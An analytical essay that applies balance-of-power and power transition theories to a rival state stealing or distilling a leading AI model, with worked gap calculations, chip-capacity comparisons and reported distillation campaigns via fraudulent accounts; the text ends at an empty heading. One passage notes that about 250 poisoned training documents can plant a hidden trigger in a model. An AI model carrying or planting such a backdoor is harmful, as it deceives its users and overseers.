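# Power parity, preponderance and war when AI capability is stolen

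## Two opposite claims about equal power and war

Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether power parity, a rough equality of strength between two states, makes war between them more or less likely. Balance-of-power theorists, including Hans Morgenthau and Kenneth Waltz, argue that equals deter each other because neither can expect an easy win, while no one can stop a state far stronger than the rest from imposing its will. Power transition theorists, who follow the political scientist A. F. K. Organski, argue that a clearly dominant state keeps the peace, and that war is most likely when a challenger that resents the existing order catches up with the dominant state.

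The two schools give governments opposite advice. According to the textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War*, the balance-of-power school implies that a government should stay level with its peers and keep any other state from getting far ahead. The power transition school implies that a leading state should keep a large lead and offer a rising rival concessions in proportion to its growth. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports no consensus on whether parity or a large imbalance is more likely to trigger militarized disputes, meaning threats, displays or uses of force between states. One reason is that the same historical data can favour either school, depending on whether the researcher asks which state in a pair starts a conflict or whether the pair fights at all.

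Great powers have mostly gained on one another slowly, through population growth, industrialisation or long arms programmes. A rival can catch up faster in artificial intelligence. A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. Copying the file may take days, while developing a leading model takes months or years. A rival can also steal the methods behind a model, or copy some of its capability without the file by training another model on its outputs (distillation). Here, "leak" means any of these done without authorisation.

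Suppose the state that leads in AI has its best model stolen by its main rival. A balance-of-power theorist might expect the theft to make war between them less likely, while a power transition theorist might expect it to make war more likely. Officials deciding how much to spend on guarding model weights, or how to respond to a theft, need some view on which theorist is right. They also need to know whether either theory applies, because both concern the overall power of states, of which AI is one part.

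### Measuring the gap

The *leader* is the state ahead in the capability under discussion, and the *challenger* is the strongest state trying to catch up with it. A state can lead in AI but trail in shipbuilding. The leader and challenger form a *dyad*, or pair of states, which is the unit in most statistical studies of war. A world of 200 states has 19,900 dyads.

Researchers compare the members of a dyad by dividing one state's capability by the other's, which gives the *capability ratio*. Most of them take the figures from the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC. As *The Balance of Power and War* explains, the index combines a country's share of the world total on six measures: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. A state with 10, 12, 30, 20, 18 and 18 per cent of those totals has an average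 share of 18 per cent, or a score of 0.18. Against a leader on 0.20, its ratio is 0.9. (None of the six numbers would move on the day a model was stolen.)

*Parity* conventionally means that the weaker state has at least 80 per cent of the stronger one's capabilities. The table shows what happens as a challenger grows while the leader stays at 20 per cent of the world total.

| Challenger's share of world capability | Weaker state as a percentage of the stronger | Position |
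|---|---|---|
| 4% | 20% | Leader probably preponderant |
| 12% | 60% | Clear lead, short of parity |
| 16% | 80% | Parity begins |
| 20% | 100% | Exact equality |
| 22% | 91% | Challenger ahead, still parity |
| 26% | 77% | Parity over, challenger clearly ahead |

The 80 per cent line is a convenient cutoff for sorting cases, and there is no particular reason to expect a pair of states at 79 per cent to behave differently from a pair at 81. *Preponderance* has no agreed number. It means a lead so large that the weaker state could not expect to win a war. Whether a lead is that large depends on terrain, allies and what the war is about, as well as on the power ratio.

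*Overtaking* occurs when the challenger passes the leader. In the table, this happens in the middle of the parity band. Dong Sun Lee uses "power shift" for any significant change in the military or economic balance, whether the gap narrows or widens, and "power transition" only when the rising state surpasses the declining one in aggregate power. Theft can produce a shift much more easily than a transition, because a copied model is at best as good as the original. Copying alone can bring a challenger level with the leader in AI, but to get ahead the challenger has to build something better or make better use of what it took.

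Summaries of power transition theory place the danger of war at slightly different points. Chadwick (2002), summarising a book by Ronald Tammen and colleagues, places it where a dissatisfied challenger reaches approximate parity with the dominant state. An account on the website E-International Relations places it where the challenger reaches parity "or even" overtakes the dominant state. The theft of an AI model fits the case of a challenger approaching parity better than that of one overtaking.

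Both summaries include *dissatisfaction*, a state's judgement that the existing order gives it less than it should have. Dissatisfaction cannot be inferred from capability ratios. A challenger with 18 per cent of world capability but 6 per cent of the votes in an important institution has an obvious grievance, though its rulers may not care. Another government with 18 per cent of both may want change because it feels cheated over a lost province.

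*Preventive war* is war begun now because the attacker expects to be relatively weaker later. A leader whose generals put the chance of winning at 70 per cent today and expect it to be 50 per cent in five years has a preventive motive, whatever else is in dispute with the rival. In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Levy distinguishes this from pre-emption, a response to an attack that seems imminent. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, Levy contrasts Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, a preventive strike against a future threat, with its pre-emptive attack on Egyptian airfields in 1967.

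Writers on advanced AI also use the term *decisive strategic advantage*, which means the ability to get one's way against all rivals and to keep that position indefinitely. This is much harder to achieve than preponderance. In the table's top row, the leader is far stronger than a rival with 4 per cent, but the rest of the world together still holds 80 per cent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take seriously the possibility that AI far more capable than humans could give one state a decisive strategic advantage. If the leader was about to gain one, a leak deprives it of much more than an ordinary lead.

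### Level, direction and speed

A challenger with 80 per cent of the leader's capability may have been at that level for thirty years, climbed from 60 per cent over two decades, or jumped from 60 per cent in the past week. It may also have once been the leader's equal and now be falling behind. This year's ratio alone does not distinguish these cases, although the people running the two countries would see very different situations.

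The gap in power between two states has a level (its size at a given moment), a direction (whether it is narrowing or widening) and a speed (how fast it is changing). People arguing about parity and war often shift from one of these to another. The balance-of-power claim, in its simple form, is about the level. According to *The Balance of Power and War*, power transition theorists care less about the balance itself than about changes in it. Two contented states that have been equal for a century are therefore a poor test of their theory, even though a dataset would count them as a case of parity.

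Gibler argues in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict* that state capabilities, and the differences in capability between neighbours, are largely static. If so, comparing equal with unequal neighbours mostly means comparing states that have long been equal with states that have long been unequal. That comparison is weak evidence about what happens when a power gap closes in a week.

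After a theft, two sides can be close to equal whether the challenger is falling behind or pulling ahead. Suppose the leader's AI scores 100 on a made-up scale and gains 5 points a month, while the challenger's scores 60 and gains 3. The challenger steals the leader's model and jumps to 100. If both then improve at their old rates, the challenger will stay above the 80 per cent line for twenty months, but it will fall further behind throughout. If the stolen model instead helps the challenger gain 6 points a month, it takes the lead at once. Measuring the balance on the day after the theft would give the same result in both cases, because it leaves out how fast each side improves afterwards.

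Levy suggests that when the leaders of a declining state cannot tell how far a rival will rise, they take a fast rise as a sign that it will rise far. A fast rise also leaves them less time to rearm, find allies or negotiate, which makes force more attractive. He treats the expected size of the shift separately from its permanence, and expects leaders to be more willing to fight over a change they think will last. In the mid-1930s, British leaders expected Germany's gains to be temporary, which he calls the critical factor in their choice of appeasement. A government that expects its next AI model to restore its lead has a similar reason to wait.

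The closest historical parallels to a leak are what Levy calls step-level increases in military strength, which are sudden rather than gradual. His examples include Russia's completion of the trans-Siberian railway (which alarmed Japan before their war of 1904), the Czech arms sales to Egypt in 1955, and Iraq's nuclear programme. He notes that the usual capability indices don't capture any of these adequately, and the same would be true of a stolen model. The comparison is loose, though, because the other side saw these increases coming, and a state has a preventive motive only while there is still something to prevent. The victim of a theft may learn of it only afterwards, when an attack could at most stop the thief from using the model or building on it.

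### From a leak to a war

Anyone who argues that theft will lead to war, or that it will help to keep the peace, has to get through five steps:

1. A leak takes place.
2. It raises the challenger's AI capability towards the leader's.
3. The added AI capability increases the challenger's national power.
4. Leaders on at least one side perceive the change.
5. Their perception alters a decision about whether to fight.

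The probabilities of the steps multiply. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole chain would hold about a third of the time; at 50 per cent each, it would hold about 3 per cent of the time. These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. But a case that sounds likely at every stage can still be unlikely as a whole, so each step needs its own evidence.

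A leak may not raise the thief's capability much. A thief without enough chips to run the model at scale, or without engineers who can improve on it, has a file that will soon be out of date. However, Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts think espionage could make any AI advantage short-lived. That is conjecture, and how much of the gap a leak closes depends on what was stolen and who stole it.

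A stolen AI model leaves most of Morgenthau's nine components of national power unchanged. These range from geography and resources to national morale and the quality of a country's diplomacy. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues add that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change much. But Levy gives a reason not to rely too heavily on measures of total power. In 1914 German leaders worried most about the forces Russia would have by 1917, while Japanese leaders in 1941 worried about resources and American economic strength. If governments fear particular kinds of power, a jump in AI alone might frighten one of them even if the overall balance barely changes.

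Then somebody has to notice the change in power. For Levy, the preventive motive arises from leaders' perceptions of decline, and those perceptions can be wrong. Errors are easy with AI because it is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Rendall and colleagues expect rival governments to reach such different conclusions about how it affects the balance of power that both might enter a war believing they had a good chance of winning. A successful secret theft makes error more likely, since the thief knows about it and the victim may not. A leading state may also wrongly believe its model has been stolen and act on a change that never happened, in which case the argument starts at the fourth step whether or not there was a leak. Duan argues that dominant states also struggle to identify their challengers, partly because a rising state may deliberately accommodate the stronger one to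 keep early hostility down.

The two schools disagree about how a shift in power affects the decision to fight. Both can accept that a leak has made the challenger stronger and that everyone knows it. The balance-of-power theorist then predicts more caution, particularly from the leader, who can no longer expect to get away with aggression. The power transition theorist focuses on the challenger, who may now think it can win a better deal by force. Someone who worries about preventive war thinks the leader may be tempted to attack before things get worse.

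Leaders who see the balance moving against them often do not fight. Levy notes that Britain did not go to war as the United States overtook it at the end of the nineteenth century, and that the United States did not use force to keep the Soviet Union and then China from acquiring nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war against a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But if a rival seemed about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, they think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

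## How far a leak closes the gap in AI

A leak can raise a challenger's AI to the leader's level or barely improve it. Much depends on whether the challenger gets weights, methods or only a model's answers.

### Weights, methods and answers

A thief with stolen weights and enough chips can use the leader's model straight away. It can also fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) without doing any research of its own, as the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). But the copy's capability stays roughly where it was on the day of the theft.

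Stolen methods help the thief with every model it builds afterwards, though they give it nothing to run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to improve it. A company that had stolen this technique before publication could have made each of its later models more useful. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. At that rate, a challenger whose methods are a year out of date needs nearly three times as much computing power to match the leader, and stealing the leader's methods would remove that disadvantage.

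Methods are also harder to guard than weights, since some are simple enough to explain in a conversation. Experts at a RAND workshop said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which underlies most of today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. The thief still needs chips, data and good engineers to use a stolen method, and the advantage ends once other companies work out the same idea. The two kinds of theft also overlap, because a model's weights can reveal some of the methods behind it.

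Distillation usually gives the challenger less than either. The challenger queries the leader's model through its ordinary public service and picks up some of the skills it asks about, but it needs a decent model of its own to start from. It also can't distil a model it can't query. Lohn (2026) noted in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission in April, that Anthropic had not opened its Mythos model to general use, so China would have to steal it to find out what it could do.

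### The distillation campaigns

Most of the publicly documented copying of American models by Chinese companies is distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, accused three Chinese AI companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (Fortune, 2026). In April the White House accused mainly China-based groups of copying American models on an industrial scale.

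Anthropic then made a larger accusation in a letter to two senators dated 10 June. It blamed operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba for more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Reuters saw the letter and reported that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). The accounts averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day in total but only about 26 a day each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. That may help explain why such campaigns are hard to spot.

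The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a company learned. Of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000. A small set of well-chosen questions could teach a model more than millions of routine ones, and outsiders can't see which questions the companies asked or what they did with the answers.

The broadest official account came in September 2026, when the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens (words or fragments of words) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at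 least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They said Chinese companies got around regional restrictions by using a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations", and saved money by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

The agencies described distillation as the core of the six companies' development strategy and said that it greatly shortened their development times. They inferred its central role from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are stronger evidence of how hard the companies tried than of how much they gained. Some details also look wrong, since the agencies listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025. The mistake may be only in the dates, and it does not clear DeepSeek, but it is a reason not to rely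 on the finer details.

China's government rejects the accusations. In July, after American officials threatened sanctions, its Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the charges lacked evidence and that Washington was applying a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry repeated much of this in September, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *China firmly opposes US groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It called distillation common and neutral, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to self-reliance and cooperation, though Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) acknowledged that she had not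 read the American reports.

None of these replies, as published, addresses the fake accounts or the intermediaries. The Commerce Ministry did argue that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for copying to explain them. This has some force, because a company has little time to copy a model that is a few weeks old. But distillation can improve a model late in its training, when most of the work is complete. The agencies allege that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026.

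Even if every allegation about the accounts is true, it is unclear whether distillation breaks American law. Lohn could not say for certain whether the statutes on computer crime, copyright or economic espionage cover it. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, may have the most defensible view of how much distillation helped. Just Security quotes him as calling it "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress.

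### Has any state stolen a frontier model?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). In February 2026 Google said it had not observed advanced persistent threat groups (skilled, patient hacking teams that often work for governments) directly attacking frontier models, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (2026). In April Lohn listed weights among the things that China "may want to steal", but the testimony described China's actual conduct as recruiting researchers, smuggling chips and using American models' outputs.

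This silence is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. A government that had stolen a model would have good reason to use it in secret, so a lab can't rule out theft just because no public model resembles its own. The Washington Times (2024) recounted a story from the consultancy Gladstone AI about a security official at an American AI lab who made this mistake. The official wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's work.

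The defences are also not strong enough to rule out theft. RAND grades the protection of model weights on five levels, and attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at about level 3, which should stop criminals and disloyal employees but not a capable state. In 2023, hackers broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and got details of how the company's AI systems worked.

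It is not obvious that China badly wants American weights. Lohn thinks that American companies are racing to build the most capable AI, while Chinese ones try to reach the most users with cheap models that are good enough. The Chinese government blocks American AI services at home, and it may fear depending on a foreign model in a crisis. It also has reason to worry about sabotage, which might deter its military from using an American model. Studies have shown that as few as 250 documents in the training data can plant a hidden trigger in a model. But Lohn expects China to become more tempted to steal the weights. The best models now give an advantage in cyber operations, and the companies that make them keep lists of thousands of newly discovered software flaws, which would be worth stealing even without the model.

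### How many months behind

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this measure, the United States built every leading model from 2023 to December 2025, when the data end. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a low of four and a high of 14. In April 2026, Lohn estimated the gap at about half a year.

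The newest figure, from May 2026, compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Epoch AI reported that since January the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and eight points. Chinese companies lead in open models, so this roughly approximates the national gap. The figure predates Kimi K3, and the gap may have changed since.

The two countries look even closer on other measures. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index found the top American and Chinese models only 2.7 per cent apart in performance. This need not contradict measures that show a wider gap, because a small difference in test scores can take months of work to close.

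The 80 per cent threshold for parity is not meaningful on Epoch's index, because the index has no natural zero. At the end of 2025 the best American model scored about 154 and the best Chinese one about 145, which is 94 per cent of the American score. But Epoch set the scale by giving one model a score of 130 and another a score of 150. If it had chosen numbers 120 points lower, the same two models would have scored 34 and 25, and the Chinese score would have been only 74 per cent of the American one. The gap is still meaningful when measured in points or months.

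Estimates in months also involve some judgement. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models in jumps, so there is seldom an earlier American model with the same score as a new Chinese one. Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025, scored 145, just above an American model from March and just below one from April, so it was about seven months behind. However, Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2 Thinking runs from 143 to 147, and the leading models took more than three months to improve by that much.

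These figures cover only models that outsiders can test. The leading companies also have unreleased models, and The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that these are the ones most worth stealing. A thief who took one could have a better model than any on the market, but would not be ahead of the company that built it.

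### What one stolen copy is worth

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Suppose the leader keeps up this pace, and the challenger is eight points behind and improving equally fast. If the challenger steals the leader's best model, the gap falls to zero.

The challenger now has two things: a copy that does not improve, and its own research programme, which is still eight points behind the leader. Its best model at any moment is the better of the two. The leader pulls away from the copy at 14 points a year, until the challenger's own models catch up with the copy and make it useless. After *t* years, the gap in points is

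gap = the smaller of 14*t* and 8.

The full gap is back after 8/14 of a year, or just under seven months, and sooner if the leader improves faster. In Epoch's figures for early 2026, eight points corresponds to four months of progress, or 24 points a year, so the challenger would be eight points behind again in four months. A single copy therefore helps the challenger for exactly as long as it was originally behind.

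The result changes if the challenger steals repeatedly, or if it learns something from the copy that improves its own research. The table shows the gap in points at the original pace of 14 points a year. A minus sign means the challenger is ahead.

| What the challenger does | Just after the leak | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steals one model and only uses it | 0 | 3.5 | 7 | 8 |
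| Distils once, closing half the gap | 4 | 7.5 | 8 | 8 |
| Steals the latest model every three months | 0 | 3.5, then 0 | 3.5, then 0 | 3.5, then 0 |
| Learns to build models as good as the copy, then improves at its old pace | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learns this and speeds up to 17 points a year | 0 | −0.75 | −1.5 | −3 |

The campaigns the American agencies describe look most like a mixture of the second and third rows, with many partial copies made over nearly two years. If their account is right, the gap of four to seven months already reflects the benefits of distillation. Better defences might then widen the gap, while continued distillation at the same rate might only maintain it.

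The fourth row shows why the leader should guard its methods as well as its weights. If the thief can work out how the leader built the model, the gap can stay closed without a second theft. Even then, the challenger moves up by eight points and goes on growing at the same rate as before.

### Could the copy speed up research?

The challenger overtakes the leader only in the last row, and it does so because its own research has become faster. That speedup could happen if AI models do much of the work of building their successors. The Cipher Brief article warns that stolen internal models, especially those designed to automate AI research, could help Chinese developers build the next generation of models.

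There is some evidence of a follower using a leader's model in this way. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory describes MiniMax using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write, analyse and refine its own software. But MiniMax did this without stealing any weights. If a challenger can already use such tools, or has its own from a few months earlier, stealing a model helps it only to the extent that the stolen model is better. Nobody appears to have measured that difference.

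The leader also has the model that the challenger stole. If the model raises both sides' pace from 14 points a year to 17, neither gains on the other. To overtake, the challenger would have to get more help from its copy than the leader gets from the same model and its successors. It could do this with better researchers or by putting more of its chips into research, but then it would overtake because of those advantages, not the theft alone.

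A stolen copy could help a challenger much more if research speeds up as models improve. Lohn describes American companies as hoping for AI that can improve itself repeatedly and give its owner a runaway advantage. If they succeeded, a challenger eight points behind would also be improving more slowly than the leader, and the gap would grow every month. A theft just before the leader's progress accelerated might keep the challenger from falling too far behind to catch up, provided it had enough chips to follow. Without this feedback, a single leak raises the challenger's level once but does not permanently change its growth rate.

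## Whether equal AI means equal national power

A challenger that steals enough to match the leader's AI may still be far behind in aggregate power, meaning the overall capacity to fight and coerce. How much the theft matters depends on how the two states compare in other sources of power, which researchers disagree about, and on how AI combines with those sources, about which researchers have little evidence.

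### Has China already passed the United States?

China passed the United States long ago on CINC, the index that most statistical studies of war use. In 2007 China scored 0.199 and the United States 0.142. The United States therefore had 72 per cent of China's capability, which already put the two countries outside the parity band. The newest edition of the data, Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, runs to 2022. China's lead has probably grown since 2007, because its share of world steel output has risen from about a third to more than half, and iron and steel count for as much in the index as military spending.

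Hardly anyone in 2007 thought China could have beaten the United States in a war, although China scored high on the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). Larger countries tend to score higher on the index, and China has many people, soldiers and steelworks. A conscript with a rifle counts the same as a submariner in the index's total of military personnel.

Organski and Jacek Kugler used gross national product when they tested power transition theory in 1980, and many people still treat the size of the economy as a rough guide to power. But whether China or America ranks first depends on how GDP is converted. In 2024 China's economy was about 64 per cent the size of America's at market exchange rates, but about 30 per cent larger after adjustment for China's lower prices.

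The political scientist Michael Beckley argues that GDP also overstates the power of populous countries, since a poor state has to spend much of what it produces on feeding and policing its own people. Beckley therefore multiplies GDP by GDP per head. China has about four times America's population, so if its GDP is *g* times America's, its GDP per head is *g*/4 times America's, and its score on Beckley's measure is *g*²/4 times America's. China's score is about 40 per cent of America's with the price-adjusted figures and 10 per cent with the market ones.

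| Measure | China as a percentage of the United States |
|---|---|
| CINC, 2007 | 140% |
| GDP adjusted for prices, 2024 | about 130% |
| GDP at market exchange rates, 2024 | about 64% |
| GDP × GDP per head, adjusted for prices, 2024 | about 40% |
| GDP × GDP per head, at market exchange rates, 2024 | about 10% |

Mark Souva's measure counts military equipment and leaves out the economy. It more closely reflects what a state could fight with next month, but it doesn't count the factories that could build more.

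*Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China* (Moyer, Meisel and Matthews, 2022) found that China's capabilities pass America's before 2060 in 26 of its scenarios, most often in the early 2040s. So depending on the measure, the transition that worries power transition theorists happened a generation ago, is about 15 years away, or may never happen.

None of these measures counts AI directly. A new data centre adds a little to GDP when a company builds it, and a little to CINC's energy figure when it starts drawing power. A better model running in the same building adds nothing to CINC, and it adds to GDP only as far as it raises output.

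Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that there is no sound basis for calculating national power from a list of resources, which would also rule out adding AI to the list and recalculating. There is no common unit for comparing tanks with banks or diplomats, and few resources convert easily from one use to another, so whoever builds an index chooses the weights more or less arbitrarily. Kitchen also shows that the underlying data can be unreliable. Nigeria's GDP grew by 89 per cent overnight in 2014 because its statisticians updated their methods, and nobody concluded that the country had become almost twice as powerful. Correlates of War records that an early version of the CINC data listed 15.2 million Russian military personnel for 2000 instead of 1.004 million, and that correcting this one entry cut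 Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05.

Kitchen accepts that aggregate power is a useful baseline for building theories about war, and objects mainly to governments using it to judge what they can do. The alternative is to assess power one domain at a time, starting from what a state is trying to make another do. This is good advice for someone planning a response to a theft. But power transition theory and balance-of-power theory both rely on some notion of overall strength, so applying them to a theft requires an assumption about how AI contributes to that strength.

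### The same theft under two assumptions

Take two states that split everything except AI 60:40. The leader also has 80 per cent of the pair's AI capability and the challenger 20 per cent. A theft then makes AI 50:50. (The 80:20 split is invented for the sake of the example.)

Suppose first that AI is added to CINC's six components as a seventh of equal weight. Before the theft, the leader's seven shares add up to 6 × 60 + 80 = 440 and the challenger's to 6 × 40 + 20 = 260, so the challenger has 59 per cent of the leader's power. After the theft, each has an AI share of 50, so the totals are 410 and 290. The challenger then has 71 per cent of the leader's power, which is still short of parity.

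Suppose AI multiplies everything else by making every soldier, factory and laboratory more effective. Before the theft, the leader has 60 × 80 = 4,800 and the challenger has 40 × 20 = 800, or 17 per cent of the leader's total. Afterwards, the leader has 3,000 and the challenger has 2,000, or 67 per cent. The challenger gains 50 percentage points but is again short of parity.

The two assumptions imply similar balances of power after the theft but different ones before it. If AI is one component of power among seven, the leader had a clear lead and now has a smaller one. If AI is a multiplier, the leader was probably preponderant and has just lost that position. Copying cannot make the multiplier work better for the thief than for the victim, so the challenger's overall position relative to the leader ends up exactly matching its position in everything other than AI.

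That makes the starting position important. The table repeats the calculation for challengers of different strengths, with the same theft each time.

| Challenger's power apart from AI, as a percentage of the leader's | AI as a seventh component, before and after | AI as a multiplier, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38%, then 46% | 10%, then 40% |
| 67% | 59%, then 71% | 17%, then 67% |
| 100% | 84%, then 100% | 25%, then 100% |
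| 140% | 112%, then 133% | 35%, then 140% |

A theft moves the challenger from far behind to parity or beyond only in the last two rows, and only if AI is a multiplier. Someone who trusts CINC would put China in the bottom row, where American power rests entirely on the AI lead and a leak overturns it immediately. Someone who prefers Beckley's measure would put China in the top row or below it, where no theft of AI could bring parity. The choice of index therefore determines whether a leak could produce the situation that either theory describes.

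AI could also fall somewhere between the two assumptions. One way to write this is

power = everything else × AI^*k*,

where *k* is 0 if AI makes no difference and 1 if it is a full multiplier. For the 60:40 pair, the challenger's position before the theft is ⅔ × (¼)^*k* of the leader's. With *k* at 0.1 that is 58 per cent, almost the same as in the seven-component case. With *k* at 0.5 it is 33 per cent. Nobody has measured *k*, and it need not be the same for a cyber campaign as for a war over a mountain pass.

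### Copies need chips

Stealing a model makes the two sides equal in the quality of their best model. Both examples assume this makes them equal in AI overall, but what a state can do with AI also depends on how many copies it can run. That depends on chips, which no one can copy over a network.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated how much power the buildings could use from the cooling equipment on the roofs, then combined this with Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the site held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type. Together these have about as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee,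 the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much. Even at the top of the range, the Chinese site would have about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

It is also growing more slowly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects the equivalent of 141,000 H100s there by early 2028, about 1.7 times the present figure. The record for a single site has been doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and would grow about sixfold over the same period at that rate.

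National figures, which are a better basis for comparing two countries than two sites are, also show an American lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in total computing power at about nine to one. Dan Wang puts it at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026). The gap in new chips is wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, although not all of Nvidia's customers are American. A shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need partly explains this gap. Epoch AI calculated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would still be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

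Parrack concludes that if the two countries had equally good models, as they might after a leak, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers as China. If China put half of its chips into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much computing power left for everything else. RAND's commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) had made a similar argument the year before, predicting that China would match American models by the end of 2025 but remain far behind in total computing power. The prediction about models overestimated China, at least on Epoch AI's index.

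If a country's AI capability is the quality of its model times the number of copies it can run, then equal models and a nine-to-one split in chips would leave AI capability divided 90:10 after the theft, rather than 50:50. The challenger in the 60:40 example would then have 56 per cent of the leader's power if AI is a seventh component, and 7 per cent if it is a multiplier. Both figures are lower than the example's figures for before the theft, because the invented 80:20 split gave the challenger a larger share than the real distribution of chips does.

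This calculation probably overstates the importance of chips. The ninth copy of an AI analyst rarely adds as much as the first, and some jobs need only a few copies. Parrack accounts for these diminishing returns in research, where an American lab with 3.5 times the chips of a Chinese rival might work only about 1.9 times as fast (close to the square root of 3.5). China could also pool its chips while American companies keep theirs separate. If four American companies each held a quarter of the nine units, each would have only a little more than twice China's total.

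Chips can also benefit countries other than the one that owns them. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that the infrastructure behind America's advantage also helps Chinese models spread. That helps Chinese companies find customers, but it would be much less useful to a government that wanted to run a stolen model in secret or keep running it during a war with the United States. Lohn reports that China has obtained billions of dollars' worth of controlled chips by smuggling, yet as of April 2026 it had bought none of the American chips that Washington had recently allowed it to buy. Its policy was apparently to favour domestic suppliers even if that meant shortages.

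### Turning a model into power

A state with both the model and the chips still has to put them to use. Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that past industrial revolutions favoured countries that spread a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through their whole economies more than those that invented it first. Spreading it took decades and large numbers of ordinary engineers. If AI follows that pattern, a theft shortens a process of many years by some months, and most of what the process requires cannot be stolen.

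This argument does not obviously favour the United States. Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that the Chinese government aims to use AI as a general-purpose technology in manufacturing, health care, research and government, not to build human-level AI. A country that is good at this might gain a great deal of power from second-best models. The balance of national power could then shift towards China without a leak, while a leak that closed the last few months of the model gap would hardly affect it.

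Michael Horowitz, in his work on the diffusion of military power, argues that adopting a major military innovation takes money and organisational change, and that many states that can afford the equipment fail to reorganise. A navy could buy or build an aircraft carrier, the standard example, and still need years to learn how to operate aircraft from it in bad weather. With AI, most of the money goes on chips and electricity, and the reorganisation means letting software do work that officers now do, which many officers will resist. The victim of the theft faces the same resistance, so its own model may be adding less to its power than its rival fears.

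In a 2019 article on why China had not caught up with American military technology, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that modern weapons have become too complex to reproduce from plans and samples alone. Copying them also takes the know-how that large teams carry in their heads and working habits. In Lohn's civilian example, a company with stolen designs for an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest features on chips, would still struggle to build one and would need decades of experience to keep it running.

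The Gillis' argument fits model weights poorly, because a stolen file needs no reverse engineering and works as well for the thief as for its maker. The argument applies better to the next stage, when somebody has to connect the model to sensors, weapons, factories and the people who run them. Even there it may be weakening. Lohn notes that as companies hand work over to AI agents, they digitally record much of the know-how that used to exist only in their employees' heads, so a thief can steal that too.

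### When AI might multiply everything else

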